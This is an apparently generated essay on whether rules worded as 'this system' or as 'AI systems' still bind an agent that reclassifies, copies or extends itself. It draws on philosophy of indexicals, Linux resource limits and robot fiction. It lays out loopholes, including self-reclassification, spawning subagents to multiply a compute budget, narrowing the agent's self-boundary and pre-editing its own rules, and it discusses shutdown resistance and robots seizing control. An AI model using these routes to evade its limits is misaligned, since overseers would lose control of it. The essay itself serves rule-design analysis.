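# Rules about "this system" and rules about "AI systems": which still bind when an AI reclassifies, copies or extends itself

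## What self-indexed and category-based rules are

Self-indexed and category-based rules are two ways of wording a constraint on an artificial agent, a computer program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. A self-indexed rule refers to its subject as "I" or "this system" without describing what the system is, as in "this system must not copy itself to another machine". A category-based rule covers every member of a named class, as in "AI systems must not copy themselves to other machines". The two wordings forbid the same things for a single program that knows it is an AI system and makes no others. They forbid different things when the agent revises its view of what it is, builds or starts another agent, or when someone duplicates it.

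Neither label is standard, but the distinction is familiar. Legislators write rules for classes of people. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1970s about what the word "I" contributes to a belief, and their examples apply to rules with little change.

### The missing premise

Written as schemas, the two wordings look like this:

- Self-indexed: I do not do X.
- Category-based: for every x, if x is an AI system, x does not do X.

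In logical notation, the category-based schema is ∀x (AI(x) → ¬D(x)), where D(x) stands for "x does X". An agent that has adopted the self-indexed rule can apply it directly to its next action. From the category-based rule alone, an agent can derive only the conditional "if I am an AI system, I do not do X". To conclude "I do not do X", it also needs the premise "I am an AI system". An agent that believes it is something else can sincerely hold the category-based rule, apply it to every other program it meets, and do X without contradicting itself.

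Statutes have the same structure. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, the second chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that even a criminal statute, the kind of law closest to a direct order, covers a whole class of people, who are "expected to see that it applies to them". Face-to-face instructions are secondary because officials cannot tell each member of a society separately about every required act. Citizens must supply the premise "I am one of those people" themselves. If a citizen gets it wrong, a court can supply it instead, so a driver who honestly believes that his van is not a goods vehicle still has to pay the fine.

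A category-based rule for an AI agent has that backstop only where somebody outside the agent classifies it and can act on the result, and often nobody does. If the rule works through the agent's own reasoning, because its makers trained it in or wrote it into the agent's instructions, its effect depends on the agent's self-classification, its own judgement of which kinds of thing it is. If the agent decides it is outside the category, the rule no longer guides what it does, even if its makers think the rule still applies.

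### What the word "I" adds

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The philosopher John Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that "I" designates you when you use it and Perry when he does.

An earlier paper, Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), opens with Perry following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker each time Perry circles the counter, until he realises that he is the shopper, stops, and rearranges the sack in his cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. The explanation fails if "I" is replaced with his name, because "John Perry is making a mess" would stop him only if he also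 believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again.

A description works no better than a name. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still need to believe that he is that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. The belief about the bearded philosopher would then be false, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

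In a category-based rule, "AI system" is a description, like "the bearded philosopher". The agent must also believe "I am one" before the rule can guide its conduct. The description can also stop fitting the agent, or seem to the agent to have stopped fitting, while the agent goes on acting as before. A self-indexed rule avoids both problems because it refers to the agent without using a description.

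Even a true belief about the right individual may not lead to the right action. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a messy shopper in the glass, fails to recognise himself, and truly believes that the man he sees is making a mess. He would speed up in pursuit. An agent reading a usage log could be in the same position. It sees that process 4471 has gone over its limit, files a report on process 4471, and carries on computing because it does not know that it is process 4471. Philosophers dispute whether *all* action needs an "I"-thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* sets out the sceptics' case, and Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, holds that action needs only "now"-thoughts. But even the sceptics grant that an "I"-thought prompts the shopper to act.

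David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) drew a more general conclusion than Perry's supermarket paper of the same year. It treated every belief as the ascription of a property to oneself. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a world has that property or no one does, so the belief amounts to a belief about the world, which Lewis calls *de dicto*. Other properties belong to only some of a world's inhabitants, and a belief that ascribes one of those is irreducibly *de se*, about oneself.

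He uses a story about two gods to argue that no set of facts about the world can replace such beliefs. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which world he inhabits, and so knows every fact about it, but doesn't know which of the two gods he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

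Two computer processes could be in the same position as the gods, each with a complete inventory of the data centre. The class rule limits process A, which is an AI system, but not process B, which isn't. Each process knows the rule and every case it applies to, but neither can tell whether it must stop. The example is artificial, but it shows that adding facts to the inventory would not help, because process A would still lack the knowledge "I am process A".

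Lewis extends the account from belief to desire, and rules, like desires, guide action. His two gods find their world good and want to inhabit exactly that world, but neither cares which god he is. Similarly, an agent could want AI systems in general to keep within their limits without wanting anything about its own conduct.

Another of Lewis's cases, borrowed from Perry, bears on duplicates. A madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed the same of himself, and Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way relevant to the belief, yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. According to Lewis, both men ascribe the same property to themselves, but only Hume has it. Perry would say that they share a belief *state* but believe different things. On both descriptions, two individuals can be in the same internal state, and the state concerns whichever individual is in it. For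 rules, this shared point matters more than the difference between the descriptions. If two machines each contain the rule "I use no more than 100 units", the wording is the same, but "I" refers to a different machine in each.

### Whom a rule binds and what it forbids

*Laws, Commands, and Orders* describes a statute as general in both the class of persons it applies to and the type of conduct it concerns. The two also vary independently in rules for AI agents. A rule about computing power might forbid an agent to use more than a certain amount itself. It might instead forbid the outcome of total use on a cluster exceeding that amount, whoever causes it.

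Moral philosophers know this as the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) credits the terms to Derek Parfit and an earlier formal test to Thomas Nagel. Nagel's test is to state a reason as a principle about every person p and every act A, then check whether p appears in the "if" clause. "If A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A" is neutral because the happy person's relation to p does not matter. "If A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A" is relative because the "if" clause mentions p. Parfit calls a theory neutral if it gives all agents common aims and relative if it gives different agents different aims.

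By Nagel's test, a category-based rule is not neutral just because it covers everybody in the class. In "every AI system keeps its own use to 100 units", the words "its own" refer back to each system. The rule therefore gives each system a separate tally to watch and no reason to care about anyone else's. "Every AI system keeps total use on the cluster to 100 units" gives them all a common aim. Self-indexed rules divide in the same way, into "I keep my own use to 100 units" and "I keep total use on the cluster to 100 units".

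A rule that limits an outcome covers whatever the agent builds without having to mention it, but it also covers everything else that affects the outcome. For example, an agent told to hold down total use on a shared cluster has a reason to shut down other people's programs. From here on, "self-indexed" and "category-based" refer to rules about an agent's own acts, unless the wording makes an outcome explicit.

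### What an agent can make, and what can happen to its categories

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent builds or starts to act for it, while continuing to exist itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subagent whose only aim is to make money. The subagent may propose plans that destroy the world to make more money. The survey adds that an agent can create subagents by accident when it searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain agents. A rule about "whatever I make" therefore has to work even when the agent does not know what it has made.

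A *successor* is an agent built to take over from the one that built it. The first agent has the power to decide exactly what to build, but the successor Demski and Garrabrant have in mind is much more intelligent than its maker.

A *copy* is a duplicate identical to the original at the moment of copying, and a *fork* is a copy that has since diverged. In operating systems, "fork" refers to the act of duplication itself. The Linux manual's entry for *fork(2)* describes a call by which a running program, or process, duplicates itself. Parent and child then run in separate memory spaces, whose contents match at the moment of the call. After that they run independently, and both read a rule that began with "I" in the parent. The discussion of copies and forks takes up this difficulty.

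An *ontology* is the set of entities and states in which an agent's model describes the world. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it has replaced the ontology in which its goals or rules were stated. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic, or do not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate any state of the world. De Blanc proposes a method for translating the old goal into the new model. A change of self-classification can be much smaller, because the agent may keep all its categories, including "AI system", and only move itself from one to another.

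### Inheritance and attribution

Two further kinds of rule deal with what an agent makes. An *inheritance rule* binds an agent and requires every agent it makes to carry the same rule. An *attribution rule* counts whatever an agent's creations do as the agent's own actions. People would ordinarily describe both as "the limit covers your subagents", but the two rules allow very different totals when the limit is on something that adds up across agents.

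Linux has a working example of each. According to *getrlimit(2)* in the Linux manual, the system can limit how many seconds of processor time a process may use. At the soft limit, the process receives a signal that terminates it by default. If it catches the signal and keeps running, the system kills it at the hard limit. An ordinary process can lower its own hard limit but can't raise it again. A child process inherits its parent's limits, but its processor-time counter restarts at zero, according to the older *fork* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual. A parent with a limit of 100 seconds and one child can therefore use 200 seconds between them, and a parent with ten children can use 1,100 seconds in total.

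Control groups work on the other principle. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that Linux can arrange processes in a tree of groups, where each new process starts in the group of the process that created it. A restriction on a group also applies to every group beneath it, so the limits on subgroups can safely add up to more than the limit on the group above them. If a group has 100 units of memory and contains two subgroups with limits of 80 each, either subgroup may use 80, but together they can never use more than 100. This is close to attribution but not identical, because the system counts usage against the group, whereas an attribution rule would count it against the process that started the new one.

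In both cases the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit from outside, so no process has to judge what it is. An AI agent that has to apply a rule to itself has no kernel to enforce it, so it matters which agent holds the rule. An inheritance rule gives the subagent a rule of its own. Under an attribution rule, the subagent is unchanged and the maker has to track how much of the limit the subagent uses. The subagent may never learn that the limit exists, in which case the maker also has to ration the subagent's use.

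When a rule covers conduct that can't be added up across systems, inheritance and attribution differ only in which system the rule binds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutting it down, despite the incentives that rational agents have by default to resist. If a subagent inherits corrigibility, it accepts shutdown itself. Under attribution, a subagent that resists puts its maker in breach, which gives the maker a strong reason to build carefully but does not make the subagent switch off.

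### One agent, 100 units, four wordings

For example, an agent might have a limit of 100 units of computing power for a task, where a unit is any fixed quantity of computation and use adds up. Its makers could have worded the limit in any of four ways. The agent might then stop counting itself as an AI system, or it might start one subagent to help with the task. In the table, each event happens alone, and the agent applies the rule as it understands it, with no court or kernel to correct it.

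| Rule | Wording | The agent stops counting itself an AI | The agent starts one subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indexed | "I use no more than 100 units." | Still 100 | 100 for the agent; no limit on the subagent |
| Category-based | "Every AI system uses no more than 100 units." | No limit | 100 each if the subagent counts as an AI; otherwise no limit on the subagent |
| Inheritance | "I use no more than 100 units, and every agent I make carries this same rule." | Still 100 | 100 each |
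| Attribution | "I use no more than 100 units, counting as mine whatever my creations use." | Still 100 | 100 in total |

In the table, the inheritance and attribution rules still bind after reclassification only because both begin with "I". If they began with "every AI system", both would lapse along with the category-based rule. The inheritance rule also contains a class word, "agent". A maker that regards its helper as a mere script would conclude that it has made no agent and passed nothing on. The attribution rule, as worded here, avoids this problem by referring to "creations", but it leaves open how far down the line a creation's own creations still count.

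The category-based rule covers a new subagent from its first moment because the subagent is an AI system, so nobody has to remember to pass the limit on. But the rule limits each system separately and doesn't add up their use, just as a fishing rule that allows each angler five trout lets a family of six take home thirty. With *n* subagents, all of which count as AI systems, the category-based rule permits 100 × (*n* + 1) units. The inheritance rule permits the same total if *n* includes subagents started by other subagents. Under either rule, an agent that needs 1,000 units can get them by starting nine subagents, without any of the ten exceeding its limit. Under the attribution rule, the same ten agents would have 100 units to share.

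## The case for rules about "this system"

A self-indexed rule binds an agent whatever the agent believes it is. In the table above, the agent that stopped counting itself as an AI system was still limited to 100 units. If it next decided that it was a legal person, or a simulation of a dead mathematician, "I use no more than 100 units" would still rule out the same actions. Arguing with the agent about its nature would therefore not help anyone who wanted it to exceed its limit.

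This holds even when a self-image is completely mistaken. In *So You Think You Exist?*, the philosophers Jenann Ismael and John Pollock imagine a man called Rudolph Lingens who wakes up believing about himself everything Elvis Presley believes about himself. The two men describe themselves identically, but when Lingens thinks "I", he still refers to Lingens. If he had once promised "I will not sing in public", he would break that promise by singing in public, even if he sincerely believed he was someone who had made no such promise.

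A new self-image may still give an agent a motive to abandon a rule about "this system". An agent that comes to think of itself as a person might conclude that nobody had the right to ration it. But it would know that it was abandoning a rule that applied to it, whereas an agent with a rule about "AI systems" could exceed the limit and believe it was complying.

### Mistaking someone else for oneself

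To apply the rule, the agent also needs beliefs about itself, such as "I have used 73 units". It might know that somebody has used 73 units but be wrong about who. Howell (2007), in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*, traces philosophers' interest in this kind of mistake to Sydney Shoemaker's article "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" (1968). Shoemaker called it error through misidentification. A statement "a is F" is open to this error if the speaker can know that some particular thing is F and be wrong only in thinking that "a" refers to that thing.

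Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier given two examples, which Ismael quotes in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*. In the first, a man feels a pain in his arm after an accident, sees his neighbour's broken arm beside him and takes it for his own. He is right that an arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. In the second, he says "I have toothache", and there is nobody he could have mistaken for himself. Shoemaker argues that some uses of "I" are, like the second example, immune to this error, though not to every error.

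The immunity depends on how the speaker found out. Someone who feels a headache cannot be wrong about whose it is, but someone who infers "I have a headache" from a brain scan can be, because the scan may belong to another patient.

Ismael argues that the immunity has "nothing in particular to do with mental representation". A telephone directory for Tucson lists seven-digit numbers with no area code, because every number in it is a Tucson number. To enter one in a national directory, somebody has to add the code. The code can't be wrong if it only marks which directory the number came from. In her account, experience resembles the local directory because a pain comes with no label for its owner. Thought covers many people, so it needs a label, and "I" marks the source.

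If she is right, a machine can have it too. Suppose a process adds one to a private counter each time it uses a unit of computing power, and the counter doesn't record who owns it. The process can go from "73" to "I have used 73 units" without picking the wrong process, because "I" only marks whose counter it is. But it could be wrong if it reported "process 4471 has used 73 units" to a log for the whole cluster, since it may have misread its own process number. A self-indexed limit needs only the step from "73" to "I have used 73 units".

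This immunity has two limits. First, software is easy to rewire, so an engineer or an intruder could copy another process's counter into this one's memory. The process would then believe "I have used 73 units" on the usual grounds and be wrong about whose units they were. The immunity therefore holds only while the channel carries only the agent's own states. Second, it protects against error only about whom the belief concerns. An agent that wrongly concludes "I am not an AI system" has identified itself correctly but misdescribed itself. Shoemaker's immunity doesn't prevent that error, which is the one that releases an agent from a category-based rule.

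### Building an "I" with no self-description

In *Now*, the computer scientist Haythem Ismail describes an agent that could hold a self-indexed rule of this kind. In English, the reference of "I" depends on the speaker, but an agent's internal language has only one user, so its "I" always refers to that agent. Ismail concludes that this internal "I" is a constant, like a name, with a special connection to action, rather than an indexical.

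His design has three layers. The top layer holds the sentences, written in a formal logic, that the agent reasons with. The middle layer holds the routines for basic actions and a variable that tracks the current time. The bottom layer controls sensors and motors. When the agent begins a basic action, a single rule starts the routine and adds a sentence to the top layer recording that "I" performed that action at that time. This step uses no description of the agent. The agent doesn't even need a name, and if it has one, "my name is Perry" is just another sentence in the top layer.

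Ismail tests the design on Perry's messy shopper. The agent has a standing instruction to clean up whenever it believes "I am making a mess". At 12:01 it learns that the author of a certain article is making a mess, and does nothing. At 12:02 it learns that it is that author, infers "I am making a mess", and cleans up.

The agent could enforce a prohibition by checking whether the rule forbids a routine before running it. For a budget, it would count the records that begin with "I". The belief "I am an AI system" would be another sentence in the top layer. Ismail's agent only adds beliefs, so it would need an extra mechanism to withdraw this one. If it withdrew the belief, the constant, the records and the check would all remain in place.

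The shopper's two minutes also show that the design leaves the agent to judge whether a description refers to it. The agent doesn't need to recognise itself for a rule against starting an action to apply, but a rule that depends on facts it learns from outside, such as a complaint about "the author" or a bill for process 4471, has no effect until it recognises that it is the one described.

Outside a narrow environment, a description is a brittle substitute for "this system". Ismael and Pollock consider a robot that thinks of itself as "the first type 17 robot constructed". They accept that this could work in a narrow environment whose properties the designer knows in advance. Elsewhere, if the robot discovers that nothing fits the description, it loses every belief about its surroundings that it had based on the description. A rule addressed to "the first type 17 robot" would likewise apply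 to nothing.

Vladimir Nesov made a related point on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* Dai had asked how people can care more about themselves than about others when nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. Nesov answered that a pointer is enough, and compared it to a file offset, a number that gives the position of data within a file. The number doesn't describe the data, and it works because it stays on the same computer. It still works if someone moves the whole computer to another building, but if someone moves only the number to a computer with different files, it leads to different data.

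Similarly, "I" still refers to the same agent after any change in the agent's surroundings or opinions, as long as the rule stays with the agent and nobody copies it to another machine.

A pointer also leaves open how much it points to. Ismael and Pollock ask what the moving pointer on a satellite navigation device stands for. It could be the pointer, the device or the device's location, and how people use the device doesn't settle which. They also describe a robot that reasons in a box on the ceiling while its hands move around the floor on electric carts. They see no clear line between this robot's parts and its supporting equipment, which might include the city's power plant.

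A limit on computing power has a serious gap if the agent can decide what counts as part of itself. An agent that sends most of its work to a database server might regard the server as part of itself or as a tool. If it regards the server as a tool, "I use no more than 100 units" allows far more computation than its makers intended. The rule binds the agent whatever kind of thing it believes it is, but the agent can loosen the rule a great deal by drawing its own boundary narrowly. Its makers can fix the boundary in advance, for instance as "all processes running under this account", but that puts a description back into the rule.

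### Minding one's own conduct

A self-indexed rule about the agent's own acts also gives it no licence to police others. "I do not switch off monitoring software" sets no aim for what other systems do. A category-based rule can be just as restrained if it makes each system responsible only for its own conduct. But it also lets the agent judge that other systems are in breach, and an agent that follows "no AI system does X" could easily start trying to stop them. Some language model developers word their firmest prohibitions as limits on the model's own acts.

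Moral philosophers have long argued about restraint of this kind. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, defines an agent-centred restriction as, roughly, one that it is sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise the total number of times it is violated and have no other morally relevant consequences. His example is a prohibition on killing one innocent person even to reduce the number of innocent people killed.

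Suppose five of the six agents on a shared cluster are about to switch off their monitors. The sixth can stop them only by freezing the cluster, which requires switching off its own monitor. If it follows the rule "I do not switch off my monitor", it leaves its monitor on, and five violations occur instead of one.

That result looks odd if violations are bad. Scheffler traces the oddity to what he calls maximising rationality, the idea that if you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the first. He argues that people reason this way in so many areas of life that such restrictions seem puzzling even to those who reject consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome.

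Philippa Foot had tried to dissolve the puzzle by arguing that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence, and that justice limits where benevolence may operate. If justice forbids an act, she held, it makes no clear sense to call its outcome "better". Scheffler replies that people understand perfectly well what it means to say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, since many moral dilemmas take that form. He also argues that the puzzle can be stated without the idea of a better state of affairs, using only the facts that fewer violations will occur if I act one way and that it would be preferable for none to occur. He adds that if the consequentialist's question were meaningless, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people, Foot included.

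Chappell (2016), in *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology*, gives an example that counts against explaining the restriction by the agent's own point of view. Suppose five people you love will be murdered unless you murder a stranger. Five murders are impersonally worse than one, and you would personally rather live with having killed than lose all five. If the murder is still wrong, it must be wrong from some third point of view, which defenders of the restriction have to identify. Chappell thinks they would probably do best to appeal to an agent's responsibility for its own acts, but doubts that this would be very compelling in such a case.

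The designer of an AI agent has a better answer, because the designer is choosing a rule for many situations rather than judging one act. The philosophers' example stipulates that one violation will prevent five, whereas a deployed agent only believes this. If the agent will switch off its monitor whenever it believes that doing so will keep five others running, anyone who can convince it of that can get the monitor switched off. A designer who wants as few violations as possible may therefore do best to build an agent that refuses the trade. This is consistent with maximising rationality, applied to the choice of design rather than to each act. But when the agent's belief is true, its refusal still lets the other five violations happen.

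Another drawback of limiting a rule to the agent's own acts is that it leaves out the acts of anything the agent builds. Stuart Armstrong's results on subagents show how an agent could exploit this gap.

### If "I" is not essential

Some philosophers deny that action needs "I"-thoughts, which might seem to remove the reason for wording rules with "I". Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, describe a man called François who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot". They think it is just as good to say that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if he ducks.

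They also have a version of the supermarket story without the "I", which Paul discusses in *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*. A shopper looks for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When he realises that they are the same man, he tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes because he connects two names for one person. On this view, Perry made the same kind of connection when he discovered that he was the messy shopper. Paul agrees that the grammar of "I" cannot support the philosophical conclusions people have drawn from it, but she suggests that Perry came to grasp, in a distinctively first-personal way, a fact he already knew.

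Ofra Magidor likewise calls it a myth that beliefs about oneself are a special kind that forces philosophers to revise their theories of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that two people with the same beliefs act differently because they have different bodies. To run, for example, Jack lifts Jack's legs and Jill lifts Jill's.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that François might hold every belief and desire on the impersonal list and still not duck, because he believes that he isn't François. But Magidor's earlier point that bodily constraints also affect what people do counts against this argument. Paralysis would stop François whatever he believed, so by the same test even the list with "I" in it would be incomplete. Stephan Torre imagines a bystander, Anais, who can magically make François duck but doesn't know it. She would be unlikely to use this power,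 so having an action available does not seem to be enough. These objections have some force against the sceptics' account of people, but less against the claim that somebody could build an agent without "I"-thoughts, which is all that Cappelen and Dever need.

Their example of such an agent is Robbie the Robot, who has a map of the world on which he is one object among many, tagged "R". His programmers connect certain commands to his limbs and give him target maps showing the states he is to bring about. To put a book on a table, he finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between that book and R, and moves the book. He has no further belief about which object on the map is himself.

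If Robbie is possible, "R uses no more than 100 units" could bind him as well as "I use no more than 100 units" binds Ismail's agent. R works because the programmers tied it to one set of limbs, much as Ismail's design ties its constant to one set of routines. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such a term an active self-name, a name for someone whom the thinker knows how to move directly. This does not support the category-based rule, because "AI system" is not tied to a single machine in this way. A name in a written instruction also lacks this tie, so an agent that reads "Robbie must not enter the laboratory" still has to know that it is Robbie.

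So the sceptics' argument changes the explanation of why self-indexed rules work, but most of their advantage remains. The important property is a built-in connection between the term and the agent's controls, and "I" is only the most familiar term with one.

Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples does support the category-based rule. They imagine a god who moves people's bodies for them. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François". An operating system that enforces a limit on every AI program from outside is like the helpful god. An agent that reads its rules and works out for itself what they require is like François under the less helpful god.

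### "I, now" and "I, at any time"

A self-indexed rule must also specify which times it covers. Ismail distinguishes two uses of "now". In "it is now raining", the word refers to the moment of speaking, but in a note on a door that reads "I am not in now", it refers to the moment somebody reads the note. A standing rule usually works like the note. An agent with the rule "I do not send customer data outside the company" applies it afresh each time it is about to act.

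That leaves a loophole. At nine o'clock the agent edits its stored instructions so that from ten o'clock they no longer contain the rule. It sends nothing at nine. At ten it sends the data, and by then it has no rule against doing so. At no moment did it break a rule that it held at that moment. Two wordings that sound alike treat the nine o'clock edit differently:

- "I, now": at every time t, I do not do X at t.
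- "I, at any time": at every time t, I do nothing at t that leads to my doing X, then or later.

The first permits the edit and the second forbids it. In an agent of Ismail's design, this difference would affect where the check has to go. If the agent makes a note at nine to send the data at ten, a check that runs when it starts an action will still catch the transfer at ten. To catch the edit, the agent also needs a check that runs when it changes its own rules.

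"I, now" has the separate advantage of stopping an agent from trading its violations against each other over time. Chappell describes deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, as claiming a special responsibility for "our own (present) actions". Because of the word "present", an agent may not send one file today even to prevent itself from sending five tomorrow. A rule to minimize its lifetime violations would require it to send the file, and Scheffler's puzzle would then arise within a single agent's history.

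The "at any time" wording above avoids this arithmetic because it restricts what the agent does at each moment and sets no total. But it can leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose sending one file today really is the only way to avoid sending five tomorrow. Sending it breaks the rule, and so does holding back, if that counts as "doing something that leads to" tomorrow's five. If holding back does not count, the agent sends nothing today, and tomorrow the rule forbids sending each of the five.

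## The case for rules about AI systems as a class

A category-based rule covers systems that its author has never heard of. The rule "AI systems must not copy themselves to other machines" already applies to a program that a company will release next year, whereas a self-indexed rule will apply only if the company remembers to include it.

A single public rule also makes inspection easier. If an inspector finds "I use no more than 100 units" in one system's instructions, other systems on the cluster may still have a weaker limit or none. If the rule is "every AI system uses no more than 100 units", the inspector can identify which programs on the cluster are AI systems and compare each one's use with the limit, regardless of how its own instructions word the rule.

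A rule for the whole class is also fairer to companies that limit their systems. Suppose two companies run the same model on the same cluster and only one limits it. That company's jobs finish later, which gives its customers a reason to leave. A rule for all AI systems removes this disadvantage because the rival has the same limit. It also makes special pleading harder. An agent with a rule about "this system" can decide that this system is an exception without committing itself to any view about others. If the rule is about AI systems, the agent has to find a difference that would excuse every system like it, or admit that it is favouring itself.

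### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules of this kind come from fiction. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Isaac Asimov first stated his three laws together in the story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, "a robot may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others.

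Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as thought experiments about a design. One story shows how a standard text can help an auditor. Robots keep "rescuing" people whose work exposes them briefly to fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain some robots without the First Law's clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. An auditor who compares these robots' law with the public one can see which clause is missing. If every manufacturer wrote its own rule beginning with "I", there would be no standard version to compare it with.

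A public text can also, in principle, be amended in one place. Clarke warns that a machine's values are mostly implicit and scattered across the system, so a later generation may struggle to replace them. Amending the text therefore helps only if the machines consult it or somebody updates them.

Asimov's First Law contains two class words. Its ban on injury looks like this in the notation used earlier:

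∀x ∀y ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → ¬Injures(x, y))

A robot can misapply the words "robot" and "human being" to itself. If it concludes that it is not a robot, it will no longer take the laws to bind it. If it concludes that it is a human being, it will count itself among those whom the laws protect and whose orders robots must obey under the Second Law. It can make the second mistake without the first, because the wording doesn't prevent something from being both a robot and a human.

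### Leaving the bound class

Two Bulgarian writers worked on the premise "I am a robot". In his novel *The Road of Icarus* (1974), Lyuben Dilov added a Fourth Law to Asimov's three: a robot must identify itself as a robot in all circumstances. Automatic Ballpoint's *The Numerous and Escalating Bulgarian Laws of Robotics* describes the novel's setting as a ship made from an asteroid, whose inhabitants live and die on the voyage. *Slavic Folklore, Communism, and Time* (2023), which dates the novel to 1976, credits Dilov with being the first to add a fourth law.

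Dilov's law is meant to resolve other people's uncertainty about who is a robot. In the novel, designers had been making robots as humanlike as they could, and people were mistaking them for humans. Asimov had already shown how hard it can be to tell the two apart from the outside. In an early story that Clarke discusses, a robot posing as a man runs for office. His opponent can't expose him by pointing to his conduct, because Asimov's laws make a robot behave much as a very good person would. Dilov's solution is to have the robot tell people what it is, which works only if the robot knows that it is a robot.

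Nikola Kesarovski's *Петият закон на роботиката* ("The Fifth Law of Robotics", 1983) describes a robot that does not know it is a robot. In a hotel restaurant, it tells a famous novelist that he is its favourite writer and hugs him, breaking his spine and all his ribs. A medical report identifies the killer as an android, which had not declared itself to the police. When the investigator shows it the report, it answers that it hadn't known it was a robot.

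The cause is an experiment in machine self-awareness that a programmer had hidden in the android's software. The manufacturer has sold 24,693 other androids of the same series. Six days later, one of them sees a man threatening a young woman in a jeweller's shop and tells him to let her go. The man calls the android a donkey, and it kicks him across the shop and kills him. Under questioning, it says it has always known it was a robot, except for a few seconds.

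The two killings are different failures, because only the second android meant to kick the man. In those few seconds, a law about what robots may do gave it no reason to hold back, but "I do not injure people" would still have applied. The first android never thought it was free to injure anyone. It believed it had a small man's strength, so a rule beginning with "I" would not have saved the novelist either. An agent that is wrong about what kind of thing it is can also be wrong about what its actions will do, and rewording the rule does not correct that.

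The authorities respond with a secret "temporary measure", the Fifth Law, which requires a robot to know that it is a robot. As a rule for robots to follow, it fails in the cases where people need it, because an android that believes it is a man will assume the law applies to someone else. In the story, the law succeeds because people act on it, spending a great deal of time and money tracking down the androids that have forgotten what they are or soon will.

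Kesarovski also shows the law leading to a worse result. Years later, robots seize a military base on Guam to stop humanity from destroying itself. Their general explains that the Fifth Law keeps them from escaping the other laws, and that the First Law forbids them to stand by while people come to harm. These robots have classified themselves correctly. The problem is now what the First Law requires, and they can no longer avoid it by forgetting that they are robots.

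### Entering the protected class

Asimov published "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" in 1974, the same year as Dilov's novel. In it, a company wants to sell robots on Earth, where the Second Law would require them to obey children, criminals and fools. Its research director builds a series of robots called George that can learn whose orders deserve obedience. George Ten asks to discuss the problem with George Nine. They advise the company to get the public used to robots by starting with simple mechanical birds and insects, which would not need the laws. The company then puts the two Georges into storage, where they continue their conversation in the brief moments when they have enough power.

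Their argument has four steps:

1. A robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person before an ignorant, immoral and irrational one.
2. Bodily differences, such as skin colour or disability, do not affect anyone's fitness to give orders.
3. The Georges are among the most educated, principled and rational persons on Earth, and differ from ordinary people only in body.
4. Their own orders therefore come before those of ordinary people.

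The company wanted its robots to accept the first two steps. The mistake is in the third, where the Georges count themselves as persons to be ranked. Clarke quotes the instruction to "disregard shape and form in judging between human beings". That is a sensible way to choose between two people who are giving orders, but the Georges also used it to decide whether a robot is a person, which it can't show.

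Kesarovski's law would not have helped, because both Georges still know they are robots. Nor would a self-indexed version, because George Ten could hold "I obey human beings", apply it to itself, and still conclude that it should obey George Nine. Changing "a robot" to "I" specifies who must obey but leaves "human being" open to reinterpretation. To fix that in the same way, the makers would have to name the people whose orders count, which would remove the general protection that "human being" gives to everyone else.

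A robot can also give another machine the protection it owes to people. In Asimov's "First Law" (1956), as Fandom's *First Law* summarises it, a robot called Emma finds a man lost in a storm on Titan. Emma protects a small robot that it built and treats as its offspring, and leaves the man in danger.

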